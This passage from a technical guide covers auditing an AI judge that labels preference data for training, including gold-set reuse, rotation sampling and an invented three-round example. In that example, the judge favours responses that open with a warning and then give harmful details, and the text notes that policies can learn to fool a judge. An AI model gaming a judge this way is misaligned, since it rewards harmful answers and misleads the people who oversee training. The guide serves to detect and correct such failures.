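Overlap measures use the policies' own probabilities to show how likely the new policy would be to write each of the old responses. Methods that reweight old data depend on this likelihood. Landesberg and Narayan calculated two such measures for each of their test policies, the effective sample size (which they raised by adjusting the weights) and coverage (the share of the old policy's responses that would be typical of the new one). They counted a response as typical if its words were, on average, no more surprising under the new policy than 90% of that policy's own responses.

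| New policy | Effective sample size, unadjusted | Adjusted | Coverage | Judge's adjusted scores pass the check on averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | Yes |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | Yes |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | Yes |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | No |

The adjusted effective sample size was above 80% for all four policies and above 90% for two, so an auditor who looked only at that measure would have trusted the old data. Yet, as described earlier, the reweighted data ranked the policies no better than chance. Old responses can have even weights, and therefore a high effective sample size, even if they look nothing like the new policy's responses. Landesberg and Narayan calculate that poor overlap inflated the standard errors for the three changed policies by a factor of 24 to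 61. The probabilities were also unreliable, since the copy with a new seed should have had an effective sample size near 100% before any adjustment but did not.

Coverage was a better warning, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on old data when coverage is below 70%. But it didn't identify the policy the judge got wrong. The larger model had the lowest coverage and passed the check, while the unhelpful policy had slightly higher coverage and failed. Four policies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a judge doesn't always go wrong on unfamiliar responses. Overlap measures can help an auditor decide where to collect labels first, but they can't replace the labels.

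### Tuning the judge on the gold set

Developers now often improve a judge by running it on human-labeled examples, studying its mistakes, editing its prompt and running it again. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of this loop. The judge's agreement with the human labels on those examples is then no longer a fair estimate of its agreement on new pairs, because each edit targets the mistakes in that set.

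Goldfarb and colleagues use such a loop, in which an AI-assisted process refines the judge where it agrees least with the experts and tests it on the gold set after every change. The process stops when agreement no longer improves or reaches the level of agreement between human experts. The scores they report for the judge come from separate test items, so the tuning doesn't inflate them directly. For source quality, they used about 230 items for tuning and 150 for testing, and for neutrality, about 100 and 160. Reporting scores on the tuning items too would have shown how much of the improvement carried over to the test items.

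*AutoRefine* (2026) splits its data further. Its loop edits the prompt of a judge that assesses code changes, using 125 to 127 labeled changes and at most five iterations. *AutoRefine* selects the final prompt on a separate validation set and measures the result on a test set. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 540 labeled items and held out 108. It then compared five judge configurations on both samples and chose one, so the 108 items may have influenced that choice even though they weren't used for tuning.

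Choosing the best of a handful of judges does little harm, but the winner's score becomes more inflated as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 15% of preference pairs. The best-scoring prompt will look about 2 points better than it really is on 600 pairs, and about 5 points better on a category with 100 labels.

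To find out whether tuning explains a drop, the auditor can label some unused pairs from the old round. Recht and colleagues would have liked to do the equivalent for ImageNet, but they knew of no reserve of images from the original collection. A training pipeline often has one. In the invented pipeline, 19,400 of the 20,000 pairs from round 1 never received a human label. If the developer stored them, the auditor can tell the two explanations apart:

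| Explanation | Gold set from round 1 | Unused pairs from round 1 | Pairs from the current round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers tuned the judge to the gold set | 78% | 69% | 68% |
| The policy's responses changed | 78% | 77% | 68% |

The same labelers should label the unused and current pairs in one shuffled batch, so that a change in their habits can't explain the difference between those two columns.

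### How much harm reuse does

Theory and experience seem to disagree about how dangerous it is to reuse a test set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) constructed a case in which the damage is severe. They generated items with 10,000 random attributes and assigned each item one of two labels by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst had 10,000 items for training and another 10,000 held out for checking. She kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations, and built a classifier that combined them by vote. It scored over 63% on the held-out items. She had used those items only to check attributes one at a time, but the small chance correlations added up when the classifier combined 500 of them.

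Recht and colleagues looked for such damage in ImageNet, after researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same images for almost a decade. They built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Slightly harder images are a likelier cause than overfitting. When the researchers used only the easiest images they had collected, they could almost exactly reproduce the original scores. Overfitting should also have hurt the newest classifiers most, because their designers had had the most chances to fit the old images, but the ranking hardly changed and the better classifiers tended to lose slightly less.

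Other evidence suggests that ordinary reuse does limited harm. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to the public test sets. That study is a stronger test than the ImageNet one because its new data came from the same source as the old. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 60% of tuning runs showed no loss from choosing settings by their validation scores, but the rest did.

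This is less reassuring for gold sets, which have a few hundred pairs and two possible labels, than for ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 images and 1,000 possible labels. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that both differences matter. With two labels, $k$ successive checks against $n$ items can inflate accuracy by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$ in the worst case. If the analyst fixes all $k$ classifiers in advance, the error grows only with $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. More possible labels make overfitting harder. The paper's best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points in 5,000 checks, or one check for every ten images. The same ratio on 600 pairs is 60 checks, which an automated tuning loop could run in an afternoon.

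Tuning loops also reveal far more than these analyses assume. Dwork and Feldman's analyst learns one number from each check, but the model that edits the judge's prompt in *AutoRefine* reads every disagreement next to its label. It could write a rule for each one, so labels that a tuning loop can read are training data, even if it reads them only once. Limiting the prompt's length, as *AutoRefine* does, may not prevent this. Dwork and colleagues prove that a short enough output can't overfit much because it carries little information about the data, but 600 two-way labels hold only 600 bits, and a long prompt can hold more than that.

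The ImageNet result does suggest that an auditor who builds a new gold set should expect the judge's score to change somewhat for reasons unrelated to the judge. Careful researchers followed a published recipe and still got a test set that was 11 points harder. Comparisons between judges may hold up better, as the ranking of classifiers did. Even that isn't guaranteed, because a policy trained on one judge's picks learns that judge's weaknesses and may fool it more than it fools other judges.

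Dwork and colleagues propose a safeguard called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a result from her training data, and the program compares it with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, she learns only that; otherwise, she gets the held-out figure with random noise added. In their experiment this prevented the overfitting. A related method, the Ladder, gives feedback only when a result clearly beats the previous best. Developers may unintentionally get some of the same protection if they ignore every result that doesn't beat the best so far. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) lists this among the explanations for the lack of overfitting.

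A small team can get most of the benefit with a simple rule. The auditor keeps about 200 pairs hidden from the developers, runs each finished candidate judge on them, and tells the developers only whether it is clearly better than the current judge. The exact score would add mostly noise, because the margin of error on 200 pairs is ±6 points.

### Pairs that no longer separate judges

A gold set can also become too easy. Early policies write some obviously bad responses, and after a few upgrades every candidate judge may spot them. If two judges differ on 3% of 600 old pairs, only 18 pairs distinguish them, and their scores can't be more than 3 points apart even if one judge is 10 points better on current pairs.

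Recht and colleagues saw this compression in CIFAR-10, a set of small images on which the best classifiers scored about 98%. A one-point difference between two classifiers on the old test set corresponded to a difference of about 1.7 points on the new, harder one.

An auditor can fix a stale gold set by adding recent pairs, which tend to be closer in quality. The auditor should draw them at random from recent rounds, because picking pairs that the current judge gets wrong would favor any replacement. A few dozen easy pairs can stay in the set as a quick check that an update hasn't broken the judge or the software that parses its replies.

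### Changed labeling criteria

Old gold labels may no longer match what people would choose if somebody has rewritten the criteria or labelers have started to read them differently. To check, the auditor can have labelers relabel 100 old pairs under the current criteria and count how many choices they reverse. If two labelers usually agree on 68% of pairs, about 32 reversals would be normal, give or take about 9. A count of 45 would suggest that the criteria have changed.

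The auditor can sometimes relabel part of the set instead of discarding all of it. If a new rule concerns only refusals, for example, only the pairs that contain a refusal need new labels. Relabeling a pair costs as much as labeling a new one, so it makes sense mainly for pairs that the auditor needs for continuity.

### Replacing part of the set at a time

Statisticians who run repeated surveys face a similar choice between keeping a sample and replacing it. *Rotation Sampling for Functional Data* (2012) distinguishes between keeping a fixed panel, drawing a new independent sample each time, and replacing only some of the units. H. D. Patterson worked out the theory of partial replacement in 1950, and William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* gives the standard account.

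Survey interviewers can ask the same household about its current employment every month and get a new answer, but a stored pair provides no new information when the judge is frozen. The auditor should therefore keep the prompt and have people label the current policy's new responses to it, as in the intermediate design described earlier.

How much this sharpens the estimate of change depends on how often the judge errs on the same prompts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a prompt's results in successive rounds, and $\mu$ the share of prompts that the auditor replaces. With $n$ labels a round and agreement $A$ in both, the variance of the best estimate of change is

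$$\frac{2A(1-A)}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1-\mu\rho}.$$

For the current level it is

$$\frac{A(1-A)}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\mu\rho^2}{1-\mu^2\rho^2}.$$

With 600 labels, 75% agreement and a correlation of 0.4, the margins of error are:

| Prompts kept from the last round | Change since the last round | Current level |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±4.9 | ±3.5 |
| Half | ±4.2 | ±3.4 |
| Three quarters | ±4.0 | ±3.4 |
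| All | ±3.8 | ±3.5 |

Keeping prompts from the last round makes the estimate of change noticeably more precise but barely improves the estimate of the current level. It improves the level estimate by correcting for chance in last round's choice of prompts, and a correlation of 0.4 is too weak for that correction to matter much.

The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption. It means that the judge matches people in both rounds on about 64% of prompts, compared with 56% if the results of the two rounds were unrelated. The auditor can estimate the correlation after one round with repeated prompts. If it is near zero, there is no statistical reason to keep any prompts from the previous round.

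Suppose the auditor keeps half of the prompts from round 4. Agreement on these 300 prompts falls from 77% in round 4 to 72% in round 5. The 300 dropped prompts had 73% agreement in round 4, and the 300 new ones have 69% in round 5. The best estimate of the change, which gives more weight to the kept prompts, is −4.6 points, with a margin of ±4.2. Subtracting round 4's overall agreement (75%) from round 5's (70.5%) gives −4.5 points, with a margin of ±4.4. This simpler method is good enough for most teams, provided they use the margin for overlapping samples.

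### A rotation schedule

For the invented pipeline, replacing half of the prompts each round is a reasonable compromise. It achieves more than half of the possible gain in precision when measuring change and still adds 300 new prompts, which may reveal failures that the old ones don't.

| Round | Prompts kept from the last round | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group C (300) | Group D (300) |
| 5 | Group D (300) | Group E (300) |
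| 6 | Group E (300) | Group F (300) |

Each group contains 100 chat prompts and 50 from each of the other four categories, so every round has the mixed allocation. All 600 pairs contain responses from the current policy.

Kept prompts can become unrepresentative if the policy trains on them. To avoid this, the developer can exclude each new group's pairs from training in its first round, which removes only 1.5% of the data. The auditor should check in every round whether agreement differs between kept and new prompts. If it does, the new prompts are the better guide to the current round.

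Other designs keep more. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of the prompts they use to test models the same from one evaluation cycle to the next and to refresh the rest. They lock the prompts they keep before each run and don't publish them. *An Evaluation of Design-based Properties of Different Composite Estimators* (2018) simulates the design of the US Current Population Survey, which divides its sample into eight groups. Each household takes part for four months, drops out for eight, and returns for another four, which allows comparisons with both the previous month and the same month a year earlier.

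A small team has little reason to bring prompts back after dropping them. Kowalski and Wesołowski (2014), in *Exploring recursion for optimal estimators under cascade rotation*, explain that when units never return, as in Patterson's case, the best new estimate can build on the previous one alone. When units return after a gap, the estimate has to go back one more step than the longest gap. Training rounds also have no seasons, so the team doesn't need returning prompts for year-on-year comparisons.

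### When to refresh early

A schedule can't anticipate every change. The auditor should draw a new set, or label a larger fresh slice, when any of these happens:

- Agreement on fresh pairs differs clearly from agreement on the old set after reweighting.
- A new category appears, or one grows so much that a few dozen old pairs carry most of the weight.
- Developers change the base model, the training method or the rules that select training pairs.
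- Developers have tested about ten candidate judges on the hidden pairs, or somebody has used those pairs for tuning.
- Candidate judges differ on fewer than about 5% of pairs.
- Somebody rewrites the labeling criteria.

The limits of ten judges and 5% are rules of thumb. A team that rarely compares judges can relax both, but it shouldn't ignore a new base model, since that can change every kind of response at once.

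### Records and handover

None of these tests works without good records. For each gold label, the auditor should store:

- the prompt, both responses, and the version of the policy that wrote them
- the round, the category, and the pair's inclusion probability
- the judge's version, prompt and original pick, with the order in which it saw the responses
- the labeler, the date, the version of the criteria, and the strength of the preference
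- every later use of the pair, especially for tuning or choosing a judge

Auditors should record a corrected label as a new entry next to the old one. If they overwrite the old label, nobody can later tell whether agreement rose because the judge improved or because the labels changed. Each version of the set needs its own number, and every published agreement figure should include that version number.

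When a new set completely replaces the old one, the auditor should run the same judge on both sets in the same round and report both figures. Showing a break in the series is more honest than joining the two series by adding the difference to all later results. With 600 pairs in each set, that difference has a margin of error of ±4.9 points, which grows to ±8.5 after three such replacements. With partial replacement there is no single break, because every round shares half of its prompts with the one before.

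### Using retired pairs for training

Once a pair has left the audit, its label can still help train a reward model or improve the judge. While training a policy in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gathered validation samples at a steady rate, each with two responses from the original model and two from the current policy. A human picked the best of the four, which showed how often the current policy beat the original. The researchers then added these samples to the reward model's training data. This was safe because each sample evaluated only the policy that was current at the time, and later policies got new samples.

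Their validation labels measured the policy, not a judge, but the same reasoning applies to an audit. A pair from round 4 can go to the developers after that round's audit, as long as nobody will use it to test a judge again. Under the rotation schedule, the auditor should also wait until the prompt has left the gold set. Otherwise, developers could tune the judge on a prompt in round 4 and the auditor would test it on the same prompt in round 5.

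The retired labels are too few to change the policy directly. Correcting the 150 or so disagreements in a round would change less than 1% of the round's 20,000 labels. The retired labels are more useful as examples in the judge's prompt or as training data for a predictor of the judge's errors.

Releasing retired gold labels for training creates another risk. Ziegler and colleagues warn that when the same people supply both the training labels and the evaluation, a model can learn their quirks and appear to improve. If the judge is trained on retired gold labels, the next gold set should include some labelers who contributed none of them, and the auditor should compare the judge's agreement with these labelers to its agreement with the others.

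## Acting on the audit: a three-round example

Suppose the auditor of the invented pipeline labels 600 fresh pairs in each of three rounds, 200 from general chat and 100 from each other category. The results are invented too:

| Category | Share of pairs | Labels per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 50% | 200 | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| Writing | 20% | 100 | 72% | 71% | 73% |
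| Coding | 15% | 100 | 74% | 75% | 76% |
| Maths | 10% | 100 | 78% | 77% | 76% |
| Safety-relevant requests | 5% | 100 | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 600 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

The total rises slightly each round, so an auditor who looked only at the total would think the judge was fine. But agreement on safety falls by 19 points. Safety has a weight of only 5%, so this drop takes 0.95 points off the total. Chat's 2-point rise, which could easily be chance, adds a full point.

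### Reading the table round by round

In round 2, agreement on safety falls from 80% to 74%. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{100}} = 0.059,$$

or 5.9 points, so the fall is about one standard error. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about 31% of the time. The auditor should watch safety but has no good reason yet to hold its pairs back.

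Reliably detecting a real fall from 80% to 74% takes about 770 safety labels in each round. A smaller number of extra labels can still help rule out a larger fall. The 74% has a margin of error of ±8.6 points, so true agreement could be as low as 65%. Another 200 labels, analyzed on their own, would give an estimate with a margin of about ±6 points.

Reading the disagreements takes less work. Suppose that in 3 of round 1's 20 safety disagreements, the judge preferred a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful details anyway. In round 2, this happens in 9 of 26. The number of other disagreements is 17 in both rounds, so this pattern accounts for the whole increase. The counts are too small to prove anything, but the auditor now knows to look for this pattern.

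In round 3, agreement on safety is 61%, down 19 points from round 1. The fall is about three standard errors (p of about 0.003) and remains significant after Holm's correction for five categories. The true fall could be anywhere from 7 to 31 points. The warning pattern now accounts for 27 of the 39 disagreements.

Agreement fell by 13 points from round 2 to round 3, with a p-value of about 0.05, which is not significant after the correction. An auditor who compared each round only with the previous one would have raised no alarm in either round. It is safer to compare each round with an early reference round as well. Reusing a fixed set from round 1 would not have helped, because with a frozen judge, agreement on safety would have been 80% in all three rounds.

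At 61% agreement, about 390 of the round's 1,000 safety labels differ from what people prefer, compared with 200 in round 1. Training starts only after the audit, so the policy hasn't learned from these labels yet.

### Checking the labelers before blaming the judge

Agreement would also fall if the labelers had become less accurate. The audit's usual second labels cover only 100 of the 600 pairs, and too few of those are safety pairs to check this. The auditor should have a second person label all 100 safety pairs from round 3, and do the same for round 1 if that hasn't happened yet.

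Suppose two labelers agreed on 82% of the round 1 safety pairs. The earlier formula for label errors then gives an accuracy of about 90% for each labeler and 88% for the judge. If the labelers still agree on 82% in round 3, the judge's accuracy has dropped to about 64%. If labeler mistakes alone had caused the fall in judge-labeler agreement, two labelers would agree on only about 54% of pairs, barely more than they would by guessing. A hundred double-labeled pairs are enough to tell 82% from 54%.

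These accuracies are rough because the errors may not be independent. The auditor should also rule out a rise in near-ties and a software update that parses the judge's replies incorrectly.

### What to do with the safety pairs

If the labelers still agree with one another, the team can send the category to human labelers, drop it for the round, repair the judge's instructions, or change the judge.

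Human labeling is the most dependable choice for the current round. *VA-Judger* (2026), which presents a model that compares generated videos that include sound, reports a similar result. In a pilot of 200 pairs whose clips were of similar quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60%, so human labels replaced Gemini's choices on all 9,146 such pairs. In the invented pipeline, labeling 1,000 safety pairs would cost about $670 at the 2023 prices, and more with specialists. If labelers are right 90% of the time, about 100 of the new labels would be wrong, compared with about 360 of the judge's.

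Human labels may be much less useful when they are rushed. When Liu and colleagues built the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, they tested three ways for people to check preference data. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full protocol, which also allowed search engines and AI assistants, raised it to 3.2.

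Dropping the safety category takes no extra work, takes effect immediately, and removes only 5% of the data. But the policy then gets no safety training that round, while the chat and writing pairs may still reward it for giving people what they ask for. Dropping the category for one round while the team fixes the judge is reasonable, but doing so for several rounds could make the policy less safe, even though every label it trained on was good.

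Repairing the instructions makes sense when the team understands the mistake, as it does here. The team could tell the judge to ignore opening warnings and assess what the response provides. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a repair limited to weak categories. Its original AI labeling procedure was right on only 55.55% of maths problems. A new multi-stage procedure raised that to 80.0%, while open questions kept the old method. The cost of labeling a prompt with nine responses rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. The judge was GPT-3.5, so a current judge may improve less.

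Changing the judge is worth trying if better instructions don't help, but a newer model may not be better at this task. Yang and colleagues tested 18 judge upgrades, and only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. Both replaced a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 4-billion-parameter one. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant gain, even before correction. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. A new judge can also be worse at other categories, so the team should use it only for safety until they have tested it on the rest.

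The team should hold back the 1,000 safety pairs and begin human labeling while it repairs the instructions. If people have time to label only 400, the team should train on those and drop the other 600. Combining the 400 human labels with the judge's labels for the other 600 would produce a set that matches a new person's labels on only about 69% of pairs.

### Why the repaired judge needs new pairs

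The team wrote the new instructions after reading the 39 disagreements, so testing the judge on the same 100 pairs would overstate the improvement. Here is an invented but plausible result:

| Safety pairs from round 3 | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 pairs the team read | 61% | 79% |
| 200 pairs the team has not seen | 62% | 72% |

On the pairs the team read, the new instructions fix 22 disagreements and create 4, an apparent gain of 18 points. On new pairs, the gain is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The new instructions do help, but the gain measured on the old pairs was almost twice as large. The judge's 72% agreement rate is still well below the 82% rate between people, so this round's safety pairs should stay with the human labelers.

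If people are labeling the whole category anyway, the test needs no extra labels. The auditor only has to set aside 200 pairs at random and hide them from whoever edits the instructions. If all five categories share one set of instructions, the auditor should also rerun the judge on the stored pairs from the other four, because a rule about warnings could change the judge's verdicts on chat pairs.

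The test covers responses from the round 3 policy. In round 4, the policy will start to learn what the repaired judge rewards, so the next audit has to use fresh pairs again. Labeling 200 safety pairs instead of 100 for the next two rounds would reduce the margin of error on safety pairs from about ±9 points to ±6.

### Sending only some pairs to people

A team that can't afford human labels for a whole category may want people to label only the pairs where the judge is probably wrong. Published systems choose those pairs in different ways.

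In Skywork-Reward-V2, human labels directed the AI labeling. Each of the eight iterations in the first stage had three steps:

1. Train a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and test it on human-labeled ones.
2. For each human-labeled pair, find similar pairs in the unlabeled pool. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice, take eight similar pairs when $p$ is 0.5 or less, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, when it is higher.
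3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in their prompts as examples.

A pair the reward model gets wrong therefore adds eight new ones, while a pair with $p = 0.9$ adds only one. The first stage produced about a million pairs, and people fully checked fewer than 500,000 of them. In the second stage, which had no human labeling, the team trained another reward model on human-verified pairs only and used it to filter tens of millions of existing pairs. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

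Liu and colleagues also compared several labeling methods with their human-verified labels:

| Labeling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

Comparing rows one and two of the table suggests that human guidance corrects many of the AI labels. In another comparison, the reward model's average score reached 79.0 after eight iterations with human guidance and 74.2 without it. The table doesn't show that AI labeling is better than human labeling, because the people who made the reference labels could use AI tools, which favors methods that also use them, and because the examples came from the same set of labels as the test.

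In that effort, fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. At that pace, they could label the invented pipeline's 1,000 safety pairs in about two working days.

Error-driven selection would also help in round 3. The auditor could take the 27 disagreements that show the warning pattern, find similar pairs among the other 19,400, and send those to people first. But this finds only errors that resemble those already found through human labeling.

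In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for suspicious labels without starting from known errors. GPT-4o labels every pair, and they train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the response GPT-4o preferred. If the reward model strongly favors the other response, they reverse the label automatically. People label the next most doubtful pairs. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that the old reward model most clearly supported.

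With human labels on 6% of a dialogue dataset, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of a summary dataset, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Human labels on the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only a little. Without the repetition and the filtering of doubtful AI labels, accuracy on the dialogue data rose by less than a point over five iterations, so human labels were not enough by themselves. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, a policy trained on the improved dialogue labels beat the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained on human labels alone.

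This method could fail badly on the safety pairs in the example. If the judge consistently prefers responses with a warning at the top, the reward model will learn the same preference and treat those labels as reliable. It might even reverse the few labels that were right. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the apparently reliable labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 20 of the invented pipeline's 20,000 pairs. If an exploit affected 5% of the apparently reliable pairs, 20 random checks would miss it about 36% of the time.

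*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the judge agrees with people on each pair. It starts from a small human-labeled set and extends its estimates to similar pairs. It then selects more pairs for people to label, choosing those that are uncertain, likely to influence the estimates, or unlike those already labeled. When the estimated probability of agreement is below one half, it reverses the judge's choice.

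On 2,949 coding pairs judged by GPT-5.4, about 101 human labels raised accuracy from 63.92% to 67.20%. That is a net gain of about 97 correct labels, compared with about 36 from replacing the judge's label on 101 random pairs. Four standard methods that used 590 human labels all lowered accuracy, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. With the much weaker judge Qwen2.5-7B, *AURA* raised accuracy on a larger set of coding pairs from 53.73% to 77.74% with about 279 labels, but results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

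How the pairs are selected explains only a small part of the gain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy rose by 3.33 points when *AURA* chose the pairs for review and by 2.80 when they were chosen at random. Removing the step that spreads evidence to similar pairs made the method reverse more than 2,000 labels, and accuracy fell from 63.55% to 53.40%. Since GPT-5.4's corrected labels were still wrong on about a third of the pairs, *AURA* would be a poor substitute for human labels on a failing safety category. The human labels it collects also can't be used to measure agreement, because it selects only the highest-ranked pairs.

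The systems above leave some pairs entirely to AI. *CropReward* (2026), a project on cropping photographs, had people label all 106,995 of its pairs and used agreement among five AI judges to decide how many people saw each one. The labelers never saw the AI votes. Having people label every pair costs much more, but they can catch mistakes that all five judges share. A team could do this for safety pairs alone.

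Another approach is to keep both the human and AI labels and account for their differences during training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies a small human-labeled sample alongside a larger AI-labeled one, and allows the human labels to be on another model's responses. For the invented pipeline, human labels on the current policy's responses would be safer, since the judge's bias on safety changed so much between rounds.

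### Why no single agreement threshold is safe

A fixed agreement threshold for stopping would not have worked well in this example. A threshold of 75% would have flagged writing in all three rounds and coding in the first, although neither shows any sign of a new problem. It would also have flagged safety in round 2, when the fall could still have been chance. A threshold of 70% would have flagged nothing until safety reached 61%.

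A judge that matches people on 72% of writing pairs may be close to the human ceiling, because people's tastes in writing differ. The same 72% on maths could mean the judge often prefers a wrong answer. *VA-Judger* considered 60% too low and sent its hard pairs to people. The 62% that Gao and colleagues measured on Chatbot Arena pairs is less alarming, because those votes came from many users, who may disagree with one another much more often.

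An agreement threshold also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from consistent ones. A judge with 95% agreement can still do serious harm if most of its mistakes reward the same trick.

Sampling error makes even a well-chosen fixed threshold unreliable. If true agreement is exactly at the threshold, measured agreement will fall below it in about half of all rounds. Holding back the category every time would waste good data, but ignoring small shortfalls would lower the threshold in practice.

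A better rule sets the response for each category before anyone sees the labels. For safety, the team might agree to read every disagreement after any 5-point fall in agreement, and to hold back the pairs if a fall from the reference round is statistically significant. It should also hold them back if the disagreements show a pattern of harmful answers, even if agreement is still high. For writing, where mistakes usually matter less, the team might respond to a 5-point fall only by collecting more labels in the next round.

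### What the audit report should state

An audit report should let readers check the agreement figures and understand the decision. It should give the number of pairs and explain how ties were treated. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many of the judge's replies the software could parse, what happened to the rest, how often the judge changes its verdict when the responses swap places, and whether padding an answer makes it more likely to win.

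For round 3, the main entries could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pairs covered | The 20,000 pairs produced by the round 3 policy and labeled by the judge |
| Sample | 600 pairs drawn at random within categories, with the number from each |
| Judge | Version, instructions, unreadable replies and how the software labeled them |
| Human labels | Version of the criteria, who labeled each category, and no ties allowed |
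| Overall agreement | 75.7% (±3.7), weighted by category share |
| Agreement on safety | 61% (±9.6), down 19 points since round 1, p = 0.003 before correction for five categories |
| Agreement between labelers on safety | 82%, based on 100 pairs labeled twice |
| Pattern in the disagreements | In 27 of 39, the judge preferred a warning followed by harmful details |
| Decision | Hold back the judge's 1,000 safety labels and have people label the pairs |
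| Next check | 200 unseen safety pairs to test the new instructions, then a fresh draw in round 4 |

The report should describe the other four categories in the same detail as safety, even though nothing happened in them. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the auditor tested five categories or searched fifty for a bad result. The report should also name the person who made the decision and say whether the team followed the rule it set in advance.

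The report also needs to cover what the audit could have missed. With 100 labels per category in each round, a fall from 75% to 70% in one category between two rounds would be significant at the 5% level only about one time in eight. The steady figures for writing, coding and maths are therefore weak evidence that the judge hasn't got slightly worse at any of them.
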